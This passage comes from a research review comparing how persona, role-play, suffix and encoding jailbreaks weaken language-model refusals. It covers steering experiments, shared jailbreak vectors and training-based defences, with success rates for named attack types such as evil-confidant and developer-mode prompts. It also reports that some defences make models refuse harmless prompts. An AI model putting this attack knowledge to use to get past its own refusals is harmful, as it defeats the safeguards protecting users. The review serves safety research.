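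The measure of success was lenient too. An automated judge counted a request as answered if the model began to respond or merely showed willingness, and human raters agreed with one another only moderately (an alpha of 0.415, where 1 is perfect agreement). A preliminary test on Gemma 7B counted a request as answered if steering worked at any of several layers. In that test, adding and subtracting the selfish direction gave nearly the same rates, 59% and 61%. Adding the coffee direction gave 78%, and subtracting it gave 58%.

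The study's explanation of why the user persona matters is more valuable than its ranking. The researchers inserted the model's internal representation of a request into a second prompt that asked it to explain the request. When they subtracted the selfish direction, the explanations became charitable. The model interpreted a request for misinformation as a request for a fictional study meant to make readers think critically, and a request about making a loud noise as a relaxing household project. It also became more likely to call the user's motives good rather than bad.

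If this explains the extra answers, the user persona works by making the request look less harmful, which is how the original one-mechanism account says all jailbreaks work. But in role-play, models often recognise the harm and comply anyway. The explanation is also uncertain because subtracting selfishness might make the model describe anything more kindly, whether or not that is why it answers. Apart from curiosity, good qualities stated in the prompt had little effect, perhaps because the model distrusted users who praised themselves.

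Ghandeharioun and colleagues also produced answers from the model's earlier layers, skipping the later ones. The complete model answered 39% of requests, while at least one of the layers they tried from the middle of the model onwards produced an answer to 55%. More attempts produce more successes, but the result is still compatible with Zhong and Li's view that refusal takes effect late.

### The same personality, prompted and steered

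Personality traits are more plausibly part of a character than a readiness to comply is. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 24 personas and a neutral control from the Big Five, the standard set of traits psychologists use to describe personality. They gave models these personas through a short system prompt, example dialogues or steering, and then made about 380 harmful requests. Llama Guard 3 judged the answers.

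| Harmful answers (%), prompted / steered | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless (low conscientiousness) | 41.4 / 29.5 | 42.0 / 9.5 | 47.0 / 4.0 |
| Psychopathic | 27.6 / 66.7 | 53.3 / 10.5 | 48.3 / 3.5 |
| Anxious (high neuroticism) | 31.3 / 8.7 | 23.0 / 11.3 | 33.8 / 4.8 |
| Open to experience | 10.5 / 81.0 | 32.8 / 11.0 | 10.8 / 3.3 |
| Conscientious and agreeable | 3.7 / 81.8 | 12.3 / 11.5 | 6.8 / 1.5 |
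| Agreeable | 2.7 / 72.3 | 7.0 / 11.5 | 10.3 / 3.3 |
| Neutral | 3.3 / not tested | 10.7 / not tested | 4.3 / not tested |
| Mean of the 24 personas | 17.3 / 61.8 | 31.6 / 10.8 | 28.9 / 3.5 |

When personas are set by prompts, careless and callous ones do much more harm than agreeable ones. The personas rank similarly by harm in all four standard models tested (rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.96). This broad match between harm and character supports the signature prediction, using ordinary traits instead of famous villains.

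The traits don't explain everything. On Qwen3.5-27B, even the agreeable persona gave more harmful answers than the neutral one. The neutral prompt describes an AI assistant and the others describe a person, so part of the rise may come from leaving the Assistant persona rather than from the new character's faults. The result for the "Calm Authority" persona is stranger. The paper lists it as conscientious, agreeable and low in neuroticism, yet on Gemma it gave harmful answers in 47.8% of cases, nearly four times the rate for the persona that was only conscientious and agreeable. Either its wording suggested more than those traits, or the persona was defined or labelled incorrectly.

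On Llama, steering makes the conscientious and agreeable persona the most harmful of all, at 81.8%, although it is one of the safest when prompted. To check whether they had steered too hard, Li and colleagues used a judge model to rate how strongly each personality showed in answers to everyday questions. They found that their steering strength gave the closest overall match to the prompts. They also report that the conscientious and agreeable persona's harmful answers were coherent and on topic.

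The reversal is less general than this case suggests. Across all 24 personas on Llama, the rank correlation between prompted and steered harm is −0.37, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). The reversal does not appear on Gemma. But the conscientious and agreeable persona stood out again on a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, where it gave harmful answers in 60.0% of cases when steered, compared with 28.8% for a neutral condition.

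Li and colleagues offer a partial geometric explanation. On Llama, the conscientiousness direction has a cosine of −0.13 to −0.22 with the refusal direction, depending on the layer, so steering towards conscientiousness also moves the model slightly away from refusing. Neuroticism is the only trait aligned with refusal. If this accounts for the harm, steering towards neuroticism should be safer than steering away from it, and the reverse should hold for the other four traits.

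| Trait steered on Llama | High: harmful answers | Low: harmful answers | As the geometry predicts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 81.0% | 40.7% | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 77.2% | 29.5% | Yes |
| Extraversion | 48.0% | 62.5% | No |
| Agreeableness | 72.3% | 45.3% | Yes |
| Neuroticism | 8.7% | 62.5% | Yes |

The geometry correctly predicts the order for four of the five traits, but it doesn't explain why steering in either direction raised the harm rate above the 3.3% seen with the neutral prompt. Steering towards refusal should not have raised it. Llama's refusals may be so fragile that almost any sizeable push weakens them, with the size of the effect depending on the push's alignment with refusal. Steering in random directions at the same strength would show how much of the 61.8% average is unrelated to personality, but the study includes no such control on Llama.

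Steering a model toward a trait may also fail to produce the character that the trait's name suggests. Li and colleagues compared activations at the layers they considered most important for safety. Activations produced by a persona prompt and by example dialogues were very similar, with cosines of 0.83 to 0.92, but those produced by steering had cosines of only 0.11 to 0.20 with those from either kind of prompt. Prompting Llama with a conscientious, kind character evidently put it into a different state than steering it along the directions for conscientiousness and agreeableness. Steering might make the model more diligent in completing whatever the user asks for, without adding the scruples that a conscientious person usually has.

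On Gemma and Qwen3.5-27B, steered personas hardly differed from one another, although prompts describing the same personalities had large effects. These two models may be robust to steering. But the researchers matched the strength of steering to that of prompting only on Llama, so the steering may instead have been too weak.

### How much a fixed gate could allow

The prompted personas provide the better test of whether the gate depends on character, because they describe a personality without telling the model to comply. In the toy model, a character's harm rate can't be higher than the share of requests that gets past the gate, so it limits how much the gate can have stopped:

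$$g_c \le 1 - P(\text{harm} \mid c)$$

With the careless persona, Llama had a harm rate of 41.4%, so it can have refused at most 58.6% of the requests. The same model refused 97.4% of Zhong and Li's requests when its system prompt described a helpful assistant. If it refused 97.4% of requests regardless of persona, no persona's harm rate could exceed 2.6%.

The two sets of requests differ, so a defender of the fixed gate could argue that Li and colleagues' requests trigger refusal less often. If the gate stopped 58.6% of their requests under every persona, the neutral persona's 3.3% rate of harmful answers would mean that it answered only 8% of the remaining requests harmfully and gave harmless answers to the rest. This could happen with mild questions, but it is harder to believe for a collection that asks for malware, weapons and fraud. However, Li and colleagues judged only whether answers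 were unsafe and did not count refusals separately.

The more plausible explanation is that the model has a refusal mechanism that weakens when it plays some characters. This also fits a result in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, where a safety-minded persona raised refusals of jailbreak prompts without any change to the model's training. The steering studies add less evidence, because steering a model along a compliant direction may be little more than telling it to comply, and steering it toward a trait may not produce the corresponding character.

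The dependence is far from total. The toy model's most dangerous character reduced the gate to 10%, but the results of these experiments can be explained without so large a drop. More than half of Llama's answers under the careless persona were still harmless, and its rate of harmful answers was no higher under the agreeable persona than under the neutral one.

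## Evidence that different jailbreaks share one mechanism

A change of persona and a string of gibberish can both weaken a model's refusals, and they may do it in the same way. If they do, character attacks and gate attacks differ only in their prompts. The strongest evidence for this comes from *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026; first released in 2024), which tested whether reversing the internal change made by one kind of jailbreak also stops the other kinds.

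### A vector for each kind of jailbreak

The researchers collected 26 kinds of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each kind that worked, they ran a model on the same requests with and without the jailbreak and recorded the activations in a middle layer, at the end of the instruction. The jailbreak vector is the average change:

$$v_j = \text{mean}(\text{activations} \mid \text{request with jailbreak } j) - \text{mean}(\text{activations} \mid \text{request alone})$$

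Each average covers 282 requests, so the details of any one request mostly cancel out. The vector contains everything the jailbreak usually adds to the model's state, whether or not it helps the attack.

The main tests used four older open-weight chat models that were often vulnerable to jailbreaks. The vectors came from jailbreaks including persona prompts, fictional settings, unusual style demands and optimised suffixes. They all pointed in broadly similar directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66 depending on the model.

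Ball and colleagues then took jailbreak prompts that had already succeeded and subtracted a vector from the model's activations as it answered. Three of the jailbreak types are persona prompts. The first casts the model as an amoral chatbot in a story, the second as an evil confidant, and the third as a version of itself in developer mode. The first also forbids refusals and the second frees the character from all rules, so neither is purely a character attack. The averages below are calculated from the paper's results for each pairing of vector and attack, with 20 prompts per pairing. Without steering, every figure would be 100%.

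| Attacks that still succeeded (%) | Persona vector, persona attacks | Persona vector, other attacks | Other vector, persona attacks | Random vector, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 0.6 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 66.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.0 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 61.3 |
| MPT 7B | 0.0 | 8.8 | 3.8 | 71.4 |

The most striking result comes from the vector built from optimised suffixes, which stopped all 180 persona attacks on the three models for which the researchers built one. That would be very surprising if gibberish suffixes and personas had nothing in common inside the model.

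Ball and colleagues also tested the reverse, adding persona vectors to the activations for plain harmful requests. The four models gave harmful answers in 47% to 87% of cases, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector. The vectors therefore contain at least part of what makes the attacks succeed.

The comparison with personas comes entirely from the models with weaker safety training. Persona prompts succeeded at most 10.8% of the time on the study's three Llama models, which had stronger safety training, so the researchers used other attacks there. The vector from each of those attacks also blocked the others. Steering did some general damage too, lowering accuracy on a general knowledge test by up to 16 percentage points in Qwen, the model with the clearest results.

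The two-level account can claim part of the evidence. In the study's early results, the vectors clustered by type, with groups for persona modulation, fictional settings and changes of style. Cosines of about 0.5 to 0.65 also leave room for large differences. If every vector consisted of a shared part of length *s* and a separate part of length *u* at right angles to it, the cosine between any two would be

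$$\cos = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + u^2}$$

A cosine of 0.5 would then mean that the shared and separate parts were equally long. Persona vectors blocked persona attacks slightly better than the other vectors did, as expected if they shared something extra. This is weak evidence, though, because so few attacks still worked under any vector.

### Whether the request looks less harmful

According to the original one-mechanism account, different jailbreaks all reduce how strongly the model represents the request as harmful. To test this, Ball and colleagues built a harmfulness vector by comparing harmful questions with harmless rewrites, such as a question about hacking into a computer rewritten as one about hacking into one's own creativity. In most of the models tested, effective jailbreaks made the activations at the end of the instruction less similar to this vector.

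However, the jailbreaks that lowered the signal most were not consistently the most successful. The evil confidant lowered it relatively little on Qwen, yet succeeded on 96% of requests. MPT 7B showed much smaller drops than the other models, although many jailbreaks worked well on it. The largest drops came from prompts that hid the request among poems or unrelated tasks, but these were not the most successful attacks.

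The researchers then removed the harmfulness direction from each jailbreak vector and steered with the remainder. If the jailbreaks worked only by reducing apparent harm, the remainder should do no better than a random vector. The next table gives averages for the persona vectors against all the attacks, again calculated from the detailed results.

| Attacks that still succeeded (%) | Whole persona vector | Harmfulness direction removed | Random vector |
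|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 1.7 | 61.4 | 66.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 1.8 | 37.9 | 56.5 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.3 | 24.0 | 61.3 |
| MPT 7B | 7.5 | 6.1 | 71.4 |

Nearly all of the persona vectors' effect came from the harmfulness direction in Vicuna 13B, but none of it did in MPT 7B. Ball and colleagues conclude that suppressing the model's representation of harmfulness is a central mechanism but not the only one. They also warn that a single contrast between harmful and harmless prompts may not capture all of that representation, which could explain the MPT result.

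Another problem is that the harmfulness vector may represent refusal instead. To check the vector, the researchers added it to harmless questions, and the models began to refuse them. Vicuna 13B, for example, would not say where to find online gardening communities. Adding a vector that represented only the decision to refuse would have the same effect.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

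In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a way to tell a model's encoding of harmfulness apart from its encoding of refusal. They studied Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it, just before the reply.

At the end of the instruction, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to accept a harmful request or wrongly refuse a harmless one. At the end of the formatting tokens, they clustered by whether the model would refuse. The formatting tokens seem to help form the decision, since removing them lowered Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%.

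Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse, so a researcher can't tell from refusals alone which one they have found. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model still said no when steered along the refusal direction, but steering along the harmfulness direction pushed it towards saying yes. Ball and colleagues' check with harmless questions did not include such a test.

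Zhao and colleagues list an earlier version of Ball's study among work that assumes the refusal direction encodes harm. If they are right, its finding about apparent harm shows little more than that successful jailbreaks make the model less inclined to refuse, which is almost true by definition. Ball and colleagues partly anticipated this problem. They repeated the analysis with a harmfulness vector averaged over the whole instruction rather than taken at its end, and found smaller drops in apparent harm in every model except MPT 7B. This is consistent with some of the original drop having been in refusal.

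Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks reduce the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. They tested optimised suffixes, persuasive rewordings and ready-made templates. They did not treat role-play as a separate category, so their result does not establish how role-play jailbreaks work.

Chowdhury and colleagues provide more direct evidence on role-play. They measured how much of the usual difference between harmful and harmless requests survived once both were inside the same role-play prompt. If *d* is the difference in average activations without role-play and *d*′ the difference with it, then

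$$\text{share retained} = \frac{d' \cdot d}{d \cdot d}$$

In three models, when role-play turned a refusal into compliance, 75% to 80% of the difference remained at the request in the later layers, but only 9% to 14% remained where the answer begins. When the model still refused, 26% to 30% remained where the answer begins.

Some of the signal at the request may have survived only because the model had not yet processed the instructions that follow it, which makes the contrast between the two positions harder to interpret. The model had already processed the persona, though, because it comes before the request.

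Some models write out a risk and then comply in character, which is further evidence that role-play can leave the recognition of harm intact. *HARC* adds that persona framing suppresses the refusal signal while the model reads the prompt, but the signal returns strongly as the model writes its harmful answer, too late for the model to switch to refusing.

Wu and colleagues show that the separation between recognizing harm and refusing varies between models. They steered three models towards a harmful reading of 100 ambiguous prompts. When they interpreted a prompt as harmful, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B refused over 93% of the time, whereas Llama-3.1-8B refused 9.5% of the time and usually wrote something dark with a warning. Recognition and refusal may occupy different directions in all three models, but in Mistral and Qwen recognition still reliably triggered refusal.

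Their main experiments include no role-play attacks. The closest evidence comes from the half of the ambiguous prompts that invited a story. In examples from Llama, a comic tale about a beagle became one about a snarling beast, and the model wrote it without refusing, but it refused an ambiguous practical question. A frightening dog gives the model no reason to refuse a story, so fiction may make it less likely to refuse when it detects something bad, even if the Assistant remains the author.

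### Different attacks on the same components

If all jailbreaks worked by one mechanism, they should affect the same parts of the model in the same way. In *JailbreakScope* (USENIX Security 2026), He, Wang and colleagues compared seven attacks on five Llama and Vicuna models. They looked for the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contribute most to refusal words such as "Sorry" or agreement words such as "Sure".

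The table gives the activity of the main refusal head and the main agreement head in three of the models. A refusal score of 1 is the level for an ordinary harmful request, and an agreement score of 1 is the level for an ordinary harmless one.

| Refusal head / agreement head | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful request | 1.00 / −0.02 | 1.00 / −0.34 | 1.00 / 0.16 |
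| Ordinary harmless request | −0.08 / 1.00 | 0.56 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 1.00 |
| Nested fiction | 0.10 / 1.00 | 0.11 / 0.99 | 0.76 / 1.00 |
| Optimised suffix | 1.00 / 0.98 | 0.85 / 0.76 | 0.99 / 0.60 |
| Automated rewriting | 1.00 / 0.98 | 0.91 / 0.78 | 0.69 / 0.52 |
| Request disguised as code | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 0.96 | 1.00 / 0.50 |

He et al. conclude that every attack suppresses refusal and strengthens agreement, but in their results only the increase in agreement appears for every attack, and for some it is tiny. On Llama-2-7B, optimised suffixes and rewriting leave the refusal head as active as for an ordinary harmful request. HARC likewise found that rewriting left the refusal signal active. This counts against the revised one-mechanism account, in which every attack weakens the refusal signal before the answer begins.

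The results also fit poorly with a simple two-level account. Suffixes are the standard gate attack, yet in Llama-2-7B they barely affect this head, while a nested story almost eliminates its activity. The suffix may suppress refusal elsewhere in the model, since this head is only part of the gate, but the figures alone are not enough to sort these attacks into gate and character attacks. The pattern also depends on the model, since the same kind of story leaves the refusal head at 0.76 in Vicuna-7B.

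He and colleagues claim more broadly that jailbreaks succeed by making harmful requests look safe to the model. They trained classifiers called probes to distinguish harmful from safe prompts using the model's activations at the last token. In Llama-2-7B, the probes classified nested fiction and disguised code as safe in every layer, but classified rewritten requests as safe in the early layers and harmful by the end. All these attacks looked safe in roughly the first ten layers, but this is weak evidence for a shared mechanism because the probes become highly accurate only after those layers.

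The probes may also be measuring refusal. When the researchers translated the directions found by two of the three types of probe into words, they got "Sure" and "certain" at one end and "cannot" and "Sorry" at the other. They report correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 between a probe's safety score for an attack and how far the attack shifts the two heads. Strong correlations would be unsurprising if both partly measure the model's readiness to refuse. The researchers also found that in some successful attacks the model began to refuse and then answered anyway, so a harmful answer doesn't require the refusal signal to be absent at the start.

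### What the shared vector might contain

Jailbreak vectors could be similar simply because most jailbreak prompts are longer than the bare request and many add instructions about how to answer. Any vector computed by comparing a prompt with and without the jailbreak will include the effects of the extra text, and those effects may be much the same whether the text asks the model to play a villain or to follow a list of style rules.

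Ball and colleagues ran three controls. A random vector of the same length stopped far fewer attacks than the jailbreak vectors did, so noise doesn't explain the results. (In one test on Vicuna 13B, attacks had a success rate of zero with a random vector, but only because the model produced nothing except a line break.) The other two controls were a vector for happiness and one for translating the request into Italian, which rarely worked as a jailbreak. Both were less similar to the jailbreak vectors than the jailbreak vectors were to one another. But neither happiness nor translation adds a long set of instructions, so these controls can't rule out that the jailbreak vectors are similar simply because jailbreaks do.

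The researchers' 26 prompts already included a better control, which reverses the rules of a refusal-suppressing attack so that it invites apologies and disclaimers instead of banning them. It has the same structure as the original attack and is about as long, but it succeeded on less than 5% of requests in all four models. Except for the Italian translation, the researchers built jailbreak vectors only for attacks that worked, so they did not build one from the reversed prompt. If that vector had also blocked other jailbreaks, the shared part would probably have been the format.

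They also did not test whether subtracting the vectors makes the model refuse harmless requests placed inside the jailbreak prompts. Without that test, it is unclear whether subtracting the vectors undoes the attack or simply makes the model refuse everything, which would block every jailbreak regardless of how each one works. Chowdhury and colleagues ran this kind of check on their own edits and found that countering the effect of a role-play scenario raised refusals of matched harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

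### A common last step

Even with perfect controls, a shared vector would not show that attacks work the same way from start to finish. Two attacks could cause the same change inside the model in different ways, and reversing that change could stop both. Developers would still need to know how each attack causes the change, because fixing the weakness that one exploits might not stop the other.

Invented vectors illustrate the same point, with the first coordinate representing the change of character and the second the loss of refusal. A persona attack moves the model by (4, 4), because the new character also weakens refusal. A suffix attack moves it by (0, 4). The cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0.71, a little above the averages that Ball and colleagues found.

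| Attack | Vector subtracted | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Persona (4, 4) | Suffix (0, 4) | (4, 0): refusal restored, character still changed |
| Suffix (0, 4) | Persona (4, 4) | (−4, 0): refusal restored, character pushed the other way |

Each vector blocks the other attack completely, although only one of the attacks works through character. Several persona vectors would also cluster, because they share the first coordinate. The two-level account can therefore explain all the main results about jailbreak vectors if a change of character weakens refusal. This could happen, for example, if a persona blocks refusal late in the computation, as Zhong and Li propose.

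The revised one-mechanism account explains the same results with the second coordinate alone. On this account, a villain prompt can make the model sound like a villain, but the villain's character isn't what weakens refusal.

To separate the two accounts, researchers would have to intervene before the step the attacks share. They could hold the model's character near the Assistant during both persona and suffix attacks, using a direction with no component along refusal, and measure the refusal signal in later layers. If the signal recovered under persona attacks but not under suffix attacks, the loss of refusal would depend on character only in persona attacks, which only the two-level account predicts. If the signal stayed just as weak under both, the change of character would be a side effect, as the one-mechanism account holds.

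A test that takes less work could start from the vectors that Ball and colleagues already have. It would remove both the harmfulness and the refusal directions from the persona vectors, then check which attacks the remainders still block. If they blocked persona attacks but not suffix attacks, that would suggest that character contributes separately. If they blocked both kinds equally well, the attacks would share something beyond harm and refusal. MPT 7B is the natural model to start with, because its persona vectors blocked attacks just as well without the harmfulness direction. The published results for these reduced vectors are averaged over all the attacks, so they don't show whether the vectors worked better against persona attacks.

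## What strengthening one level does for the other

Steering, including activation capping, changes a model only while it runs. Developers usually repair a model by training it further, so training is another way to test the repair prediction. If character and refusal are separate levels, training a model to refuse harmful requests should do little against persona attacks, and training its character should protect against those attacks without making it refuse more often. If the persona affects the gate, training at one level should also change behavior at the other.

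### Refusing in every role

In *Disentangling Intent from Role*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge a harmful request the same way whatever role the prompt assigns. Under their structural separation hypothesis, an ideal model would be as likely to answer safely with a persona as without one, though the persona could still change the model's tone.

Their training has three parts. The model learns to prefer safe answers to harmful ones, from 10,000 examples in which a persona had drawn out a harmful answer and 10,000 ordinary ones. It also practises on 15,000 harmless tasks. A third of those have answers in character, so that the model doesn't learn to treat every persona as a sign of harm. The last part is a penalty for answering a harmful request differently when a persona is present:

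$$\text{penalty} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{answers without the persona} \,\|\, \text{answers with it})$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they differ. If the toy model's gate stops 95% of harmful requests for the Assistant and 10% for a permissive character, and refusing and answering are the only outcomes, the penalty is 1.99. Raising the permissive character's refusal rate to 90% lowers the penalty to 0.02. The answers without a persona are a fixed standard, so making the Assistant refuse less never lowers the penalty.

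Li, Wen and colleagues derive the penalty from an upper bound on how much the answer can depend on the persona. The bound uses the divergence in the opposite order from the penalty, so it doesn't strictly apply to it, although both are zero when the answers match.

They tested the result with personas that were not in the training data. Averaged over seven sets of requests, the success rate of persona attacks fell from 60.1% to 5.4% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 30.2% to 5.2% on Llama-3.1-8B. The HarmBench results are the most useful for testing the repair prediction, because the study used that benchmark both with and without personas.

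| Harmful answers on HarmBench (%) | Qwen, plain | Qwen, persona | Llama, plain | Llama, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.5 | 63.3 | 12.5 | 25.5 |
| Trained without the penalty | 6.5 | 11.5 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| Trained with the penalty | 6.5 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 6.5 |

After the full training, adding a persona no longer made harmful answers more common in either model. On Qwen, the penalty itself halved the harm under personas and left the harm on plain requests unchanged, as expected under the repair prediction. On Llama, it made little difference to either.

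Most of the improvement came earlier, from preference training and the practice tasks, which account for about 92% of the total reduction in both models across all seven sets. That training included both persona attacks and ordinary harmful requests, so it can't show whether a repair for one helps with the other. Qwen's figure for plain requests is also uncertain, because the paper gives 12.5% in its defence results and 2.8% in its attack results. If the lower figure is right, training made Qwen slightly worse on plain requests.

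Role-play ability declined only slightly. On CharacterEval, a Chinese benchmark for role-play, the score for character consistency fell from 2.83 to 2.82 on Qwen and from 2.69 to 2.63 on Llama. As with MD-Shield, whose characters refuse in their own voice, a model can apparently keep a character's manner without giving the help that character would give. But refusals of harmless prompts rose from 5.4% to 9.1% on Qwen and from 12.8% to 17.9% on Llama.

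I don't think this training fits neatly into one level. The penalty applies only to harmful requests, where it pulls the whole answer, including its style, towards what the model would have said without a persona. One could describe that as bringing back the Assistant for those requests or as extending refusals to other characters.

Testing the repair prediction properly requires refusal training that never included personas. Li, Wen and colleagues tested one possible example, Self-RedTeam, an earlier defence aimed mainly at attacks that rework the instruction. It lowered the success rate of persona attacks from 60.1% to 34.0% on Qwen and from 30.2% to 20.7% on Llama, so some of its protection seems to carry over. They don't report matching figures for the attacks Self-RedTeam was designed for, so we can't tell whether it works less well against personas.

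Plain imitation of example answers did much better, lowering the rates to 12.2% and 7.5%. This would be strong evidence against the repair prediction if the examples contained no personas, but the paper does not state what they contained.

### How the training method changes refusal

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) examined how three kinds of safety training affect the refusal mechanism itself, starting from the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. In imitation training, the models learned to copy example answers. In reasoning training, they also learned to copy an explanation of why the request was safe or harmful. In preference training (ORPO), they learned to favour a good answer over a bad one.

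They used activation patching to find out which parts of the model produce a refusal. They replaced some of the activations for a harmful prompt with those for a harmless one, then measured how far the model shifted from refusing toward complying. They did this for whole layers, then for attention heads and for MLPs (the blocks that process each token separately).

In Llama, the component with the largest effect after imitation training was an attention head, which worked against refusal. After reasoning training, it was a last-layer MLP, which supported refusal. After preference training, the effect was spread over several MLPs. The attention head opposed refusal in all three versions, but its effect shrank from −0.33 after imitation training to −0.20 and −0.15 after the other two. In all three models, the refusal directions from imitation and preference training resembled each other more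 than either resembled the one from reasoning training.

The researchers then tried seven forms of harmful request, with 60 prompts in each. After imitation training, Llama gave harmful answers to 65% of role-play prompts and 56.7% of prompts that dictated a cheerful opening (a gate attack), a difference of only five prompts. Reasoning training reduced both rates to roughly 10% to 17%. After preference training, about five of the 420 prompts still worked on Llama, and none worked on Gemma.

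The training that stopped dictated openings also stopped role-play, which seems to count against the repair prediction. However, the role-play prompts may hardly have changed the model's character. The researchers based their attack types partly on *Objective Matters* (2026), another comparison of training methods. Its role-play attack casts the model as an unrestricted assistant and describes no other personality. Such a role, like Zhong and Li's compliant direction, is little more than an instruction to comply. A role with a history and a temperament would test the prediction better.

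On Qwen, the attacks that still worked after preference training were mostly encodings. Removing the vowels from a request worked 18.3% of the time and accounted for about 11 of the 16 remaining successes. This fits the view that encodings hide the request from the refusal gate and do not involve the persona.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that imitation training leaves Llama and Gemma open to such framings because their refusals depend on attention heads, which are sensitive to wording. This explanation doesn't fit Gemma well, since its imitation and preference versions both spread refusal evenly over many components, yet 31.0% of the 420 prompts worked on the imitation version and none worked on the preference version. Differences in the training data may explain more. Imitation and reasoning training used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 from a safety dataset, whereas preference training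 used 11,179 prompts, apparently all from the safety dataset.

A defence that reduces harmful answers without causing many extra refusals has not necessarily changed the model's persona. Reasoning training cut harmful answers on Gemma from 72.1% to 7.9%, while refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous rose only from 0.4% to 0.8%. Preference training raised those refusals to 31.6%.

A model that reasons about a request can still misjudge it when the request comes with a role. In one published example, the reasoning-trained Llama was asked to write misleading posts as a social media influencer. It treated the task as creative writing, judged it safe, and complied. The role made the request look harmless, which fits the original one-mechanism account. In the villain cases, by contrast, models noted the risk and complied anyway.

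Refusal training can also succeed against role-play simply because the model learns to recognise what jailbreaks look like. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) trained two Llama models on the prompts that most often drew harmful answers from them, paired with the models' own safe replies. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a set of varied adversarial prompts, fell from 11.5% and 20.1% to between 1% and 3%. But the models also refused 74–94% of harmless prompts written to resemble jailbreaks, up from 14–22%. Mixing such harmless prompts into the training lowered these refusals to 30–51% for the larger model and 52–72% for the smaller, but raised the attack success rate by 2 to 6 percentage points. The many-shot mitigations likewise depended on the format of the training attacks.

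### Warmth training and refusal

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that training a model to be warmer weakens its resistance to harmful requests, though their results are more mixed than that. Warmth is a character trait, so training for it should not affect a model's refusals if they are separate from its character.

The study's most controlled experiment used GPT-4o to rewrite the assistant's side of ordinary conversations in a warmer tone, then trained four models on the result. Harmful requests then succeeded more often on SmolLM3-3B (38.0% to 51.7%) and Qwen2.5-7B (40.3% to 49.0%), but less often on Mistral-7B (60.7% to 36.0%) and Llama-3.1-8B (95.7% to 56.3%). Llama had almost no safety training to lose, so its improvement is probably weak evidence about the effect of warmth, but Mistral's is harder to dismiss.

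Existing collections of empathetic dialogue had larger effects, though none was meant to teach models about harmful requests. Training on one of them, EmpatheticDialogues, raised attack success by 22 to 35 points on every model except Llama. But the study did not train the same models on the same amount of neutral conversation as a control. Cheung and Yang cite earlier evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data also makes models less safe, so some or all of the increase may come from further training of any kind.

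Another difficulty is that an answer counted as a successful jailbreak if it contained none of about 30 stock refusal phrases. A warm model might turn down a request gently without using any of them, or it might say it is sorry and then help. Changing a model's tone can therefore change its score even if it gives the same help. Untrained Qwen's score also varied between experiments, from about 40% in two of them to 51% in the third, so I wouldn't read much into Qwen's nine-point rise.

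Cheung and Yang also found a way to train warmth that leaves models less compliant with harmful requests than ordinary warmth training does. They rewrote the user's messages to be blunt and sceptical, a style psychologists call low agreeableness, and made the assistant's replies warm and calming. All four models became measurably warmer than before training, and harmful requests succeeded less often on all four than after ordinary warmth training. On Llama, for instance, 27.7% succeeded, compared with 56.3% after ordinary warmth training.

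The reason this worked is less clear. The paper describes the training data as free of explicit refusals, but the instructions for rewriting the assistant's replies included refusing harmful requests when needed, so the data may have contained some refusal training. A version that changed only the user's messages and kept the assistant's original replies avoids this problem, and it lowered attack success below the untrained level on all four models. Seeing the same reply given to a hostile user may teach the model a steadier character, or it may simply teach the model that it need not please the user.

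Cheung and Yang propose that warmth and compliance point in similar directions inside the model, so training one strengthens the other. Their measurements give little support to this explanation. Ordinary warmth training reduced the similarity between the two directions in every model, including the two that became easier to jailbreak. On Qwen, the similarity fell from 0.074 to 0.037 while harmful requests succeeded more often.

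### Training a character that is hard to displace

Testing the other half of the repair prediction requires training that strengthens the Assistant's character without teaching it to refuse. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published a method that could do this. They write roughly ten first-person statements describing a character, train the model to prefer answers that fit them, then train it on its own reflections and conversations in that character. They made 11 characters this way in each of three models, including a poetic one and a malicious one.

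Prompts designed to break a superficial role worked less well against the trained characters than against characters set by a system prompt or by steering. That is promising for a developer who wants the Assistant character to persist under a persona prompt. However, the test measures whether a model keeps its manner, and a model could do so while giving a harmful answer.

In one published example, caring, sarcastic, casual, protective and poetic versions of Llama-3.1-8B all declined to say where to buy steroids, each in its own style. At least for that question, changing the model's character did not stop it from refusing, though none of the five characters was malicious.

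*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* gives an example in which a model trained to have an evil character provided harmful instructions when the request was framed to suit that character. The model without that training had refused the same request when asked directly. Because both the training and the framing differed, the example can't show how much the new character alone weakened refusal.

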